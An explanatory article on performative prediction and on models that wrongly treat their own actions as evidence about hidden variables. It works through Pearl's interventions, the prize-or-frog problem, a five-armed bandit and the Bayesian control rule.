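# Performative prediction and confounding by a model's own actions

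## Prediction, action and hidden variables

Performative prediction is prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. Confounding by a model's own actions is a related problem, which also arises when a statistical model built to describe a process from outside becomes part of it. In this case, the model learned from the behaviour of people who had information it lacks. When it begins to act in their place, it may treat its own choices as evidence of that information.

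The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the performative utterance, a sentence that does something rather than describing something. For example, saying "I apologize" is itself an apology. Forecasts are normally meant only to describe, but they also have effects when drivers, lenders and school boards act on them.

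Performative prediction and confounding by a model's own actions are easy to confuse because both can lead a model to make incorrect inferences about a hidden variable. Telling them apart requires causal diagrams and a little probability theory.

### A model with a hidden variable

A joint probability model gives a probability to every combination of values that a set of variables can take. Consider the air pressure over a town (low or high), the needle of an old barometer in the town hall (pointing to *Stormy* or *Fair*) and the evening's weather (a storm or none). Write θ for the pressure, b for the reading and s for the weather. The joint model is a product of three simpler pieces, where the vertical bar means "given":

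P(θ, b, s) = P(θ) × P(b | θ) × P(s | θ)

Suppose the caretaker keeps a diary of readings and storms but never measures the pressure. The pressure is then a hidden variable, because it influences the data but does not appear in them. Statisticians also call this a latent variable or hidden parameter. In other problems, the hidden variable might be a patient's illness, a borrower's reliability or the intention behind a sentence.

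Bayes' rule turns a model of this kind into a way of learning about θ. It multiplies the prior probability of each value of θ by the probability of the evidence under that value, then rescales the products so that they sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probabilities that the model gives to the values of θ after it has taken the evidence into account. Say the pressure is low on 20% of days, and the needle points to *Stormy* on 80% of low-pressure days and 5% of high-pressure days. A glance at the needle, which points to *Stormy*, gives:

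Low pressure: 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. High pressure: 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.04.
P(low | *Stormy*) = 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80

The reading also changes the forecast. If storms follow on 70% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, the chance of a storm was 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.22 before the reading and is 0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.58 after it. The needle has no effect on the weather. The forecast changes because we infer backwards from the reading to its cause, the air pressure, and then forwards from the pressure to the storm.

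### Reading a barometer and setting one

In a causal graph, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each cause to its effect. In the barometer example, one arrow runs from air pressure to the needle and another from air pressure to the storm, with none between needle and storm. The needle and storm are still correlated because they share a cause. A common cause of an action and its outcome is called a confounder, and it makes the two more or less correlated than the action's own effect would explain.

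Suppose the caretaker now opens the case and pushes the needle to *Stormy*. The forced reading is weaker evidence of an approaching storm than an observed one would be. In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, first published in 1994, the computer scientist Judea Pearl (2013) uses a barometer to show that ordinary probability leaves out this difference. If we apply Bayes' rule using only the event "the barometer reads x", we update our beliefs in the same way whether we saw that reading or forced it.

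Pearl therefore separates two operations. Conditioning on b means updating on the reading as evidence, including evidence about what caused it. An intervention, written do(b), sets the reading from outside, so that its value tells nothing about its usual causes. On the graph, an intervention deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the other arrows alone. In the formula, it strikes out the factor that used to explain the variable, in this case P(b | θ):

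P(θ, s | do(b)) = P(θ) × P(s | θ)

Moving the barometer's needle to *Stormy* by hand leaves the chance of a storm unchanged, so P(storm | do(*Stormy*)) = 0.22. Conditioning on a reading of *Stormy* gives P(storm | *Stormy*) = 0.58. The whole gap comes from the arrow between pressure and needle, which the intervention removes.

Intervening on the barometer needle leaves the causal arrows out of it intact. If the needle were wired to a siren that clears the beach, pushing it would still clear the beach. An intervention on a variable can change the variable's effects, but it gives no information about its causes. The distinction between observing and intervening also stops mattering once those causes are known. A caretaker who knows the pressure is low will put the chance of a storm at 70%, whether the needle moved by itself or someone moved it.

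Drawing the arrows requires knowledge that the data do not contain. In the caretaker's town, the four combinations of pressure and reading have probabilities 0.16, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.76. These probabilities fit the true graph, in which pressure moves the needle, but they fit equally well an absurd graph in which the needle controls the pressure. On the absurd graph, pushing the needle to *Stormy* would produce low pressure with probability 0.80. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that a distribution does not determine how it would change if outside conditions changed. More data tend to reduce the influence of a Bayesian's initial guess about a parameter, but they do not reduce the influence of a causal assumption. For the same reason, identifying a confounder requires a judgment about what causes what, as well as statistics.

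A barometer's dial can still be correlated with the weather when someone sets it by hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* contains a variant in which the experimenter looks at the atmospheric pressure first and sets the dial to match. The experimenter acts as freely and deliberately as before, but the dial reading is still correlated with storms. If a meteorologist sets the needle on the town hall's barometer every morning to match a private instrument, visitors who see *Stormy* have good reason to fetch a coat, because the pressure influenced where the meteorologist put the needle. But visitors who move the needle themselves, without having seen the instrument, learn nothing about the weather from its new position.

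### Following an arrow that no longer exists

The meteorologist is an expert, meaning an actor whose behaviour produced the data and who may have known θ. Much of the data from which models learn to act is interaction data, which records actions and the outcomes that followed them but often omits what the expert knew.

Take a clinic's files. A doctor examined each patient, saw a laboratory result and prescribed either an antibiotic or rest. The files list prescriptions and recoveries but no laboratory results. With θ for the illness, a for the prescription and o for the recovery, the model of the doctor's practice is

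P(θ, a, o) = P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

and the graph has arrows from illness to prescription, from illness to recovery and from prescription to recovery. The illness is a confounder. A model that merely watches the doctor can make good use of this structure. The doctor has prescribed an antibiotic, so the infection is probably bacterial, so the patient will probably recover on it.

Then the clinic lets the model prescribe. Without a laboratory result, the model picks the antibiotic because doctors often do, and the choice enters its record of the case. If it updates on that entry as it did when it was watching doctors, it concludes that the infection is bacterial. Had it happened to choose rest, it would have concluded with the same confidence that the infection was not bacterial. This is self-delusion, a false belief about θ that comes from treating one's own action as an informed expert's.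 *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021), a DeepMind report, also calls these auto-suggestive delusions and introduces them with a puzzle about two boxes that hide a prize and a frog.

The illness influenced the doctor's prescription, but it influences the model's only through symptoms the model has already taken into account. There is therefore no longer an arrow from θ to the action, yet the model still infers the illness from its own prescription as if there were. The illness does influence whether the patient later recovers or relapses, so the model can validly learn about the illness from that outcome.

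*A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (Ortega and Braun, 2008) illustrates the mistake with an analogy. A statistician wants to estimate the mean of a bell-shaped distribution but has too few measurements, so the statistician generates extra numbers from the current estimate and adds them to the data. The new numbers look like measurements and have about the right spread, but they cannot improve the estimate because they were generated from it. Likewise, a model cannot improve its beliefs by treating an action it sampled from them as evidence.

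The error arises only if something relevant is hidden from the model and the expert's choices depended on it. If the clinic's files included the laboratory results and the model could consult them for each new patient, conditioning on an action and intervening to take it would give the same prediction, as they do for a caretaker who knows the pressure.

### Leaving out an arrow that does exist

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) opens with the example of a bank that estimates that a loan applicant is a poor risk and sets a high interest rate. The applicant then has larger payments to meet and defaults.

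Suppose an analyst at the bank believes that each borrower has some fixed reliability θ, and that the model's job is to detect it. The analyst's graph has an arrow from θ to default but none from the prediction, as if the prediction had no more effect on default than a weather forecast has on the weather. The real graph also has a path from the prediction through the interest rate to default. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) represent this path as a single arrow from a forecast F to an outcome Y in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their basic quantity is P(Y | do(F)), the probability of the outcome when the forecaster issues F. An analyst who omits this arrow attributes the extra defaults caused by the interest rate to θ, and so underestimates how reliable these borrowers are.

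The same misreading can also make people look better than they were. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and spend extra money on them, an example that Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work. If the help works, the pupils graduate, and an analyst who ignores the help will conclude that they were never at risk and that the prediction was wrong. Such a prediction is self-defeating, whereas the bank's forecast was self-fulfilling because it helped cause the outcome it predicted. Traffic forecasts are often self-defeating too. If an app shows a concert crowd the fastest way home, the crowd takes it and the road jams.

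Many predictions do not affect what they predict. A storm, for example, does not respond to its forecast. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which do not affect events, from public ones, which can. But even a confidential prediction can affect the outcome if somebody who can influence that outcome acts on it. The bank's credit score, for example, can be confidential and still raise the interest rate.

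Machine-learning researchers use "performative" for a somewhat wider class of effects. Customers who know that a bank scores their payment habits may change those habits to improve their scores, which changes the inputs to the prediction, whether or not the outcome also changes. Perdomo and colleagues cover all of these effects by letting the whole distribution of the data depend on which model is in use. (Like most of this literature, they use θ for the model's parameters, not for a hidden variable.) An institution that ignores its model's effect on the data sees only that the data have drifted, and Perdomo and colleagues observe that institutions usually respond by retraining.

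The two mistakes misread different evidence. The self-deluded model in the clinic misread its own prescription before anything had happened to the patient, whereas the analyst at the bank attributed a real default to the wrong cause. A model can also get one arrow right and the other wrong. The clinic's graph included the arrow from prescription to recovery all along, but the model still deluded itself. Conversely, a model might treat every one of its outputs as an intervention and still misjudge the borrowers, because an intervention only removes arrows that point into a variable. If the graph has no arrow from F to default, then P(default | do(F)) is the same for every F, and the model omits the prediction's effect on default.

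### Origins of the two ideas

The worry about predictions is much older than the one about actions. *Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field's past and future (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), begins with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity and so invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election forecasts the same year, sharpened the question by asking whether a public prediction could influence events and still come true. Economists built on their answer. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, statistics and machine learning continued to assume that a model does not affect the process generating its data, until Perdomo and colleagues named performative prediction and gave it a formal framework in 2020.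 The framework defines a model as performatively stable if it best fits the data its own use produces.

The idea of self-delusion came out of an attempt to find one principle for both learning and acting. In 2008, Ortega and Braun tried to extend adaptive data compression, in which a code adjusts itself as symbols arrive, to an agent that also emits symbols. An agent's own actions give it no information for updating its beliefs, so they borrowed Pearl's treatment of interventions. The DeepMind report of 2021 credits two papers that Ortega and Braun published in 2010 with first pointing out the problem, and applies the idea to sequence models, which predict the next item in a sequence and include today's language models. In an aside, Ortega and colleagues find an awareness of the same causal problem as early as 1944, in John von Neumann's treatment of games with hidden moves in *Theory of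 Games and Economic Behavior*, which he wrote with Morgenstern.

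## One choice under a hidden variable

The smallest case of self-delusion has three variables. In what Ortega and colleagues call the prize-or-frog problem, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other a frog. Let θ be the number of the box with the prize, a the number of the box opened, and o the contents of the opened box. The prize is equally likely to be in either box, so P(θ = 1) = P(θ = 2) = 1/2. An expert who knows θ always opens the box with the prize, and a model learns from records of the expert at work.

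The causal graph has the same shape as the clinic's, with arrows from θ to the choice of box and from both θ and the choice to the outcome.

### Watching and acting

The model may watch the expert or choose a box itself, and in either role it may or may not see θ. If it sees θ, it is right every time in both roles. For example, if the prize is in box 2, a model watching the expert predicts that the expert will open box 2 and find the prize. A model choosing for itself copies the expert by opening box 2 and predicts that it will find the prize there.

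A model that watches the expert without seeing θ at first gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize must be there, predicts that the expert will find it, and is again right every time.

Now let the model choose without seeing θ. The expert opens each box half the time, so the model imitates the expert by picking a box at random. If it treats its own choice as it treated the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picked, even though half of the boxes it opens contain a frog.

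| | Model watches the expert | Model chooses the box |
|---|---|---|
| Model sees θ | Predicts the prize with probability 1; correct | Predicts the prize with probability 1; correct |
| Model does not see θ | Predicts the prize with probability 1; correct | Predicts the prize with probability 1; the true figure is 1/2 |

### Deriving the two predictions

The false certainty comes from a correct use of Bayes' rule with the wrong input. If the model conditions on the choice of box 1, it calculates:

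P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) / [P(a = 1 | θ = 1) P(θ = 1) + P(a = 1 | θ = 2) P(θ = 2)]

= (1 × 1/2) / (1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2) = 1

The zero is there because the expert never opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. To predict what is in the box, the model averages over θ using this posterior:

P(prize | a = 1) = P(prize | θ = 1, a = 1) × 1 + P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1) × 0 = 1

The faulty input is P(a | θ), which describes how the expert picks a box. This time the model picked it. Write Q(a | θ) for the probability that the model picks box a when the prize is in box θ. The model does not know θ, and nothing else links its choice to θ, so this probability is the same for both values of θ and we can shorten it to Q(a). It then cancels out of Bayes' rule:

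P(θ | do(a)) = Q(a) P(θ) / [Q(a) P(θ = 1) + Q(a) P(θ = 2)] = P(θ) = 1/2

Q(a) is 1/2 here, but any other value would also cancel. A model that always opened box 1 would learn just as little about the prize from having opened it.

The prediction about the outcome now follows from the back-door formula. A back-door path is a route between an action and its outcome that begins with an arrow pointing into the action. Here it leads from the choice back to θ and then forward to the outcome, and it is the path that makes the expert's choices such good predictors of the prize. To leave its contribution out, we start from an average over θ:

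P(prize | do(a)) = Σ P(prize | θ, do(a)) P(θ | do(a)), summed over the values of θ

Once we know where the prize is, it makes no difference to the outcome why someone opened a particular box, so we can replace P(prize | θ, do(a)) with P(prize | θ, a). We have also just shown that P(θ | do(a)) equals P(θ). For box 1, this gives:

P(prize | do(a = 1)) = 1 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 1/2

The only change from the earlier calculation is that P(θ) replaces P(θ | a), which lowers the prediction from 1 to 1/2.

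The model can still learn from what it finds. If it opens box 1 and a frog jumps out, the prize is in box 2, and the intervention formula gives that answer because it keeps the probability of the outcome and drops only the probability of the choice. *A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* (2009) had already derived a posterior of this form for a series of choices. A self-deluded model cannot update on the frog, because it had given the frog a probability of zero and Bayes' rule would then require dividing zero by zero.

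Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) give the same kind of example with a stock trader in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. The trader can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model trained on records of the trades, without the trader's private information, learns that profit follows either action. If rises and falls are equally likely, the model buys or sells at random, predicts a profit either way, and loses money half the time. A larger model with more of the same records would do no better, since the model already predicts the trader's results perfectly.

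### An expert who is sometimes wrong

Ortega and colleagues remark that the problem also arises when the expert's choices are partly random, and leave the check to the reader. Suppose the expert opens the right box 80% of the time. Conditioning on the choice of box 1 gives:

P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.8

The model therefore predicts the prize with probability 0.8. The probability under intervention is still 0.5, because the back-door formula does not include the expert's accuracy. A more accurate expert makes the model more overconfident. If the expert were right only 30% of the time, the model would predict the prize with probability 0.3 but find it half the time, so its prediction would be too low.

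When the boxes are equally likely to hold the prize, the false belief does not make the model's choice of box worse, but it can make the next decision worse. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and someone offers the model $60 for its unopened box. The box is worth $50 on average, so the model should sell, but a model that conditions on its own choice calculates its value as $80 and rejects the offer.

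The mistake does more harm if one box is more likely to hold the prize from the start. Suppose the prize is in box 1 70% of the time, and the expert is still right 80% of the time. The expert then opens box 2 with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and so does a model that imitates the expert. If the model picks box 2 and conditions on this choice, it assigns probability 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63, to the prize being there. The correct probability is 0.30. Given the chance to switch to box 1, the model would stay with box 2, even though switching would raise its chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.70.

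### When conditioning does no harm

Conditioning and intervening agree if the model observes everything that directly influenced the expert's choice. Schulte and Poupart (2024) prove this in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* and illustrate it with a hockey or soccer player. The player shoots only when healthy and close to the goal, and scores only if the goalkeeper is unhealthy. Player and goalkeeper are each healthy with probability 1/2. A coach who sees that the player is close to the goal, but knows nothing about the player's health, can infer from a shot that the player is healthy, and so puts the chance of a goal at 1/2. If the coach orders the shot, the player may be unhealthy and would then miss, so the chance falls to 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. But if the coach knows that the player is healthy, the chance is 1/2 either way.

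A model may also see evidence about θ without seeing θ. Suppose that before anyone chooses, a croak comes from one of the boxes, and in 99% of cases it correctly shows where the frog is. If the croak comes from box 2, the model gives box 1 a probability of 0.99 and will very probably open it. With the 80% expert, conditioning on that choice raises the probability to about 0.997. The error is less than one percentage point, compared with 30 points without the croak. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect self-delusion to be negligible in many practical domains.

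This reassurance depends on the expert as well as on the observations. In *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022) point out that the size of the delusion depends on how much of the evidence about θ comes from the expert's actions and how much from the world's responses. They expect the largest delusions when θ fully determines the expert's actions and the world's responses are noisy. Their example is a driver who has heard the weather forecast and slows down for ice that is invisible on the road. A self-driving car that learned from such drivers but has no forecast may take its own high speed as a sign that there is no ice. In the box problem, if the expert is always right, then on the rare occasions when the model opens the box the croak came from, it becomes certain that the prize is in that box, despite 99% evidence that it is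 not.

Finally, conditioning is safe if the expert's choices did not depend on θ. If the expert had also been guessing, P(a | θ) would be 1/2 for both values of θ, and it would cancel from Bayes' rule just as Q(a) did. The records would then show a frog half the time, and the model would learn the right success rate. *WhatIf* (2026), a paper on robots that handle objects, proves more generally that conditioning and intervening give the same prediction as long as the recorded history contains everything that influenced both the action and what happened next. The outcome can have other hidden causes if they did not influence the action.

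A model can have a wrong belief about θ and still forecast correctly if θ influences the expert's choice but not the outcome. Suppose the expert opens box 1 on sunny days and box 2 on cloudy ones, and both boxes always contain a prize. A model without a window would draw a false conclusion about the weather from its own choice, but would still predict the prize correctly.

Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, usually avoids self-delusion without explicitly representing interventions. Ortega and colleagues explain that in its models, the agent's action only selects which probability distribution applies to the outcome. The action is not a random variable with its own causes, so the models contain no P(a | θ) for the agent to misuse.

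### When an action is evidence about θ

A model's own action can be evidence about a hidden variable. The derivation of P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ) assumed that the action does not influence θ and that θ does not influence the model's choice, and either assumption can be false.

In a variant of the game, both boxes start out empty, and a stagehand puts the prize in whichever box someone chooses just before the lid opens. The arrow between θ and a now runs from the choice to the prize's location. An intervention deletes the arrows that point into the choice. There are none here, so P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = 1. A model that opens box 1 can be certain that the prize is there, because its choice determined the prize's location. Ortega and colleagues use a reversed graph of this kind to show that the effect of an intervention depends on the causal structure.

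The other assumption fails if information about θ leaks into the model's choice. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) needs this possibility ruled out for its proofs, and lists as an explicit assumption that an agent's actions do not change its posterior for θ. To see what happens without the assumption, suppose that the lids are slightly translucent. The model's camera picks up a faint outline that sways its choice, but the history from which the model updates its beliefs omits the outline. As a result, the model opens the right box 60% of the time. The correct posterior uses the model's own probabilities, Q(1 | 1) = 0.6 and Q(1 | 2) = 0.4:

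P(θ = 1 | the model chose box 1) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6

The correct probability lies between 0.5, which comes from treating the choice as an intervention, and 0.8, which comes from conditioning as if the 80% expert had chosen. In general, the sound update uses the probability that the model itself would make that choice under each value of θ. If those probabilities are all equal, the choice gives no information about θ and the intervention formula is right. If the history did include the outline, the model would learn about θ from the outline, and its choice would give no further information.

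Schulte and Poupart argue that an agent learning from its own experience does not face such leaks, because it is aware of the causes of its own actions. That is a reasonable description of a program whose inputs are all recorded, but it does not hold for the camera in this example or for many people.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, describe a casino with two slot machines. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether a machine's lights are blinking together determine which machine the gambler feels drawn to, though the gambler is unaware of either influence. The casino uses both factors to set its payouts, so that the machine the gambler is drawn to pays out less often. Gamblers who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. State inspectors who assign players to machines at random find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, the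 legal minimum. Gamblers who notice which machine they are about to play, and then play the other one, win 45% of the time.

An agent that considers only P(win | do(a)) gets 30% for both machines and has no reason to prefer either. In simulations by Bareinboim and colleagues, standard trial-and-error algorithms did no better than choosing a machine at random. To win 45% of the time, the agent has to record its inclination as an observation before it acts. The inclination is evidence about the hidden variables because they caused it. The final action can still be an intervention, since the agent chooses it by a rule that uses only the recorded inclination.

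Philosophers disagree about how to make decisions in problems with this structure. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, consider a hidden state s that influences both an agent's action and what the agent observes next. Evidential decision theory evaluates an action using P(s | a), while causal decision theory uses P(s), because the action does not cause the hidden state. In one of their examples, a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats, and someone has to decide whether to pet a kitten. Petting it would be pleasant but would also be a sign of infection. Someone following evidential decision theory would not pet the kitten, while someone following causal decision theory would.

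Self-delusion is a mistake under both causal and evidential decision theory. In the kitten problem, P(a | s) describes the person deciding, and infected people are more likely to pet the kitten, whereas in the prize-or-frog problem, P(a | θ) describes somebody else. An evidential decision theorist who chose a box blindly would have no reason to treat the choice as evidence of where the prize was. The two theories disagree only if the agent's own choice depends on the hidden state, as it does with translucent lids, and then only about how to evaluate an action before taking it. Everitt and colleagues let both kinds of agent treat their past actions as evidence about the hidden state. With translucent lids, a causal decision theorist would therefore value each box at 0.5 while deciding, but after choosing would believe with probability 0.6 that the prize was in the chosen box.

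### Why the records do not settle the answer

The informed expert and the stagehand leave identical records. In both, someone opens box 1 in half of the cases and box 2 in the other half, and always finds a prize. The records would match even if they listed θ, because the prize is always in the opened box. But a newcomer who picks a box at random wins half the time in the expert's version and every time in the stagehand's. As in the barometer example, the data fit two graphs, and the right prediction for the newcomer depends on which graph is true.

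In half of the recorded cases, someone opened box 1 and found a prize. In the other half, nobody looked inside it, and it might have held a frog every time, a prize every time or some mixture. So someone who simply decides to open box 1 could have any chance of winning from 1/2 to 1. Such gaps are common, and *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that for almost all causal models, observational data leave some effects of interventions undetermined.

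We need the graph to calculate an action's effect, but it may not be enough. *Learning and Sampling of Atomic Interventions from Observations* (2020) gives the simplest example, in which the action influences the outcome and a hidden variable influences both. We cannot calculate the action's effect from this graph and the joint distribution of action and outcome alone. We obtained 1/2 in the prize-or-frog problem because we also knew that exactly one box holds a prize and that each box is equally likely to hold it.

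If the expert never errs, some of this knowledge has to come from outside the records. The back-door formula uses P(prize | θ = 2, a = 1), the chance of finding the prize in box 1 when it is in box 2. The perfect expert never opens box 1 in that situation, so the records contain no example of it, even if they list θ. *WhatIf* makes the same point about any actor who always does the same thing in the same circumstances, since the data then contain no evidence about the alternatives. The 80% expert sometimes opens the wrong box, so if the records listed θ, a model could learn from those mistakes that the wrong box contains a frog.

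## Repeated choices and the intervention rule

A model that conditions on its own choice makes the error worse each time it chooses again. Conditioning on the first action produces a false belief. The model chooses its second action based on that belief, then counts that action as further evidence for it.

Ortega and colleagues demonstrate this with a five-armed bandit, a slot machine with five levers, called arms. The best arm, whose number is θ, pays out with probability 0.75, and each of the others with probability 0.25. Each arm is equally likely to be the best, and θ stays the same for the whole game. The expert knows θ but pulls the best arm only with probability 0.6, and each of the other four with probability 0.1. The model knows all these probabilities but not θ, and has to play in the expert's place.

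### One unrewarded pull

Suppose the model pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. If it conditions on the pull as well as the missing reward, it calculates:

Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.030
Each other arm is best: 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.015
P(θ = 3 | a = 3, no reward) = 0.030 / (0.030 + 4 × 0.015) = 0.33

If it treats the pull as an intervention, the expert's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 drop out:

Arm 3 is best: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05
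Each other arm is best: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
P(θ = 3 | do(a = 3), no reward) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 4 × 0.15) = 0.08

The pull gave no reward, so the probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 0.20 to 0.08. The model that conditions on its own action raises this probability to 0.33.

Likelihood ratios explain the difference. A likelihood ratio is the probability of some evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. The expert is 0.6 / 0.1 = 6 times as likely to pull arm 3 if arm 3 is best as if arm 1 is best, while a missing reward is 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3 as likely. Conditioning multiplies the odds on arm 3 over arm 1 by both ratios, which doubles them. Intervening multiplies the odds by only the second ratio, which reduces them to a third.

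If the model keeps pulling arm 3 and keeps getting nothing, the two beliefs move further apart:

| Unrewarded pulls of arm 3 | Belief in arm 3, conditioning | Belief in arm 3, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.001 |

### How the false belief sustains itself

The model imitates the expert, so it pulls an arm with probability 0.1 + 0.5p, where p is its current belief that the arm is best. One unrewarded pull of arm 3 raises the probability of pulling it again from 0.20 to 0.27 if the model conditions on its actions, and lowers it to 0.14 if the model intervenes.

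Suppose the model has become almost certain that some wrong arm is the best. It pulls that arm 60% of the time and the best arm 10% of the time. If it conditions on its actions, each round multiplies the odds of the wrong arm against the best one by about 1.67, as a geometric average over the possible pulls and rewards. The missing rewards count against the wrong arm, but the model's own pulls count more strongly in its favor, so the model can keep the false belief forever. If it treats its actions as interventions, the average is 0.68, and the false belief fades.

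A model stuck on a wrong arm wins on 30% of its pulls, which is worse than the 35% it would get by picking arms at random.

The delusion does not favour any particular arm. Before the first reward arrives, there is a 20% chance that the model has pulled arm 3 and raised its belief in that arm to 0.6, and an 80% chance that it has pulled another arm and lowered the belief to 0.1, so the average belief is still 0.2. The model grows more certain from its own actions without learning anything from them, so the arm it settles on depends heavily on its first few pulls.

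### The simulated games

Ortega and colleagues print six simulated games of 20 rounds, three for each method. They label the best arm as arm 1.

| Game | Arm pulled most often | Pulls of that arm | Pulls of the best arm in the last ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning, first | Arm 3 | 19 | 0 |
| Conditioning, second | Arm 1 (best) | 17 | 10 |
| Conditioning, third | Arm 2 | 14 | 0 |
| Intervening, first | Arm 1 (best) | 14 | 9 |
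| Intervening, second | Arm 1 (best) | 8 | 8 |
| Intervening, third | Arm 1 (best) | 12 | 8 |

In the first game, arm 3 paid out on only 5 of its 19 pulls, about the rate expected of a bad arm. Those results alone favour arm 1 over arm 3 by about 20,000 to 1. But a model that also treats its own 19 pulls of arm 3 as an expert's choices ends the game with odds of about 31 billion to 1 in favour of arm 3. The intervening models tried more arms before settling on one. One of these models first pulled the best arm in the eleventh round, then pulled it in eight of the last ten rounds.

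Three games per method are too few to prove much. Four of the six models ended up on the best arm. If the method made no difference, all three intervening models would be among those four by chance one time in five.

The games are also more repetitive than they should be. Even a model certain of θ would pull its favourite arm only 60% of the time, because it imitates an erratic expert. The first game ends with 18 pulls of arm 3 in a row, which should happen in at most about 1 game in 10,000. Perhaps the simulation used a steadier expert than the one described. The table illustrates the mechanism but does not measure how often the delusion occurs.

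Vuorio and colleagues provide better evidence. They used the same bandit with games of 100 pulls and averaged each learning method's results over ten independent runs. Conditioning did much worse than the expert, while intervening came to match the expert's behaviour over the course of a game. When they varied how random the expert and the rewards were, conditioning matched the expert only if the expert's choices were noisier than the rewards. This follows from the likelihood ratios. With the payout rates above, an unrewarded pull lowers a conditioning model's belief in an arm only if the expert picks the best arm less than 3/7 (about 43%) of the time.

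*A Bayesian Rule for Adaptive Control based on Causal Interventions* reports a similar result from an earlier, even simpler simulation. There are two possible environments and an expert for each. In the first environment, the expert outputs a 1 in 90% of rounds, and the environment replies with a 1 in 60% of them, whatever the expert did. In the second, the same percentages apply to 0. An agent that conditions on its own outputs therefore changes the odds between the environments by a factor of 9 after each output but only 1.5 after each reply, so one output outweighs five replies. This agent settled on the right expert in some runs and the wrong one in others. An agent that treated its outputs as interventions always settled on the right one.

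### Updating on outcomes only

The correction for a single choice carries over to a series of choices. Write Bₜ(θ) for the posterior after round t, and h for everything that happened before that round. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the results still have to be rescaled to sum to one. A model that conditions on its actions uses

Bₜ(θ) ∝ Bₜ₋₁(θ) × P(aₜ | θ, h) × P(oₜ | θ, aₜ, h)

and a model that intervenes uses

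Bₜ(θ) ∝ Bₜ₋₁(θ) × P(oₜ | θ, aₜ, h).

The second formula leaves out the probability that the expert would have taken the action. Each posterior is built from the one before, so that probability never enters the posterior in any round. The last factor still conditions on the action, because interpreting the reward requires knowing which arm the model pulled.

Suppose that after its unrewarded pull of arm 3, the model pulls arm 1 and gets a reward. Under the second formula, the five arms had relative weights of 3, 3, 1, 3 and 3 after the first pull. The reward triples the weight of arm 1, so the belief in arm 1 becomes 9/19, or 0.47. A model that conditions on its actions would put that belief at 18/23, or 0.78.

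Ortega and colleagues also allow the hidden variable to change from round to round. The update then needs another factor, the probability of the new θ given the old one and the history so far, including the model's actions. If pulling an arm wears it out, the model should use its own pulls to predict which arm will be best next, just as the player in the stagehand example could infer the prize's location from the choice of box.

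### The Bayesian control rule

The posterior tells the model what to believe, but not what to do. Ortega and Braun combine it with a way of choosing actions, and call the result the Bayesian control rule. It requires a prior over θ, a prediction of what each action would lead to under each θ, and an expert for each θ. The experts can be people or programs, as long as the model knows how each would act. In every round, the model does the following:

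1. Draw one value of θ at random from the current posterior.
2. Choose an action as the expert for that θ would.
3. Observe the outcome.
4. Multiply the probability of every θ by the probability it gave to that outcome after that action, and rescale.

The value drawn in the first step is a temporary assumption. If the model draws θ = 3, it acts for one round as if arm 3 were the best, but the draw does not raise the probability it assigns to θ = 3. Only the fourth step updates its probabilities.

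If the model draws a θ from the posterior and imitates its expert, it takes each action with the same probability as if it averaged all the experts' choices, weighted by the posterior. With a belief of 0.47 in arm 1, the model pulls that arm with probability 0.47 × 0.6 + 0.53 × 0.1, or about 0.34. Drawing a single θ is usually easier than computing the average, especially when θ has many possible values.

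Statisticians call this procedure Thompson sampling. Ortega and Braun (2013), in *Generalized Thompson sampling for sequential decision-making and causal inference*, trace it to a 1933 paper by William R. Thompson about testing two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. Thompson suggested dividing the patients according to the probability that each drug was better. If drug A has a 70% chance of being better, 70% of the next patients get A and 30% get B. That way, a good drug that does badly at first by chance still gets further trials.

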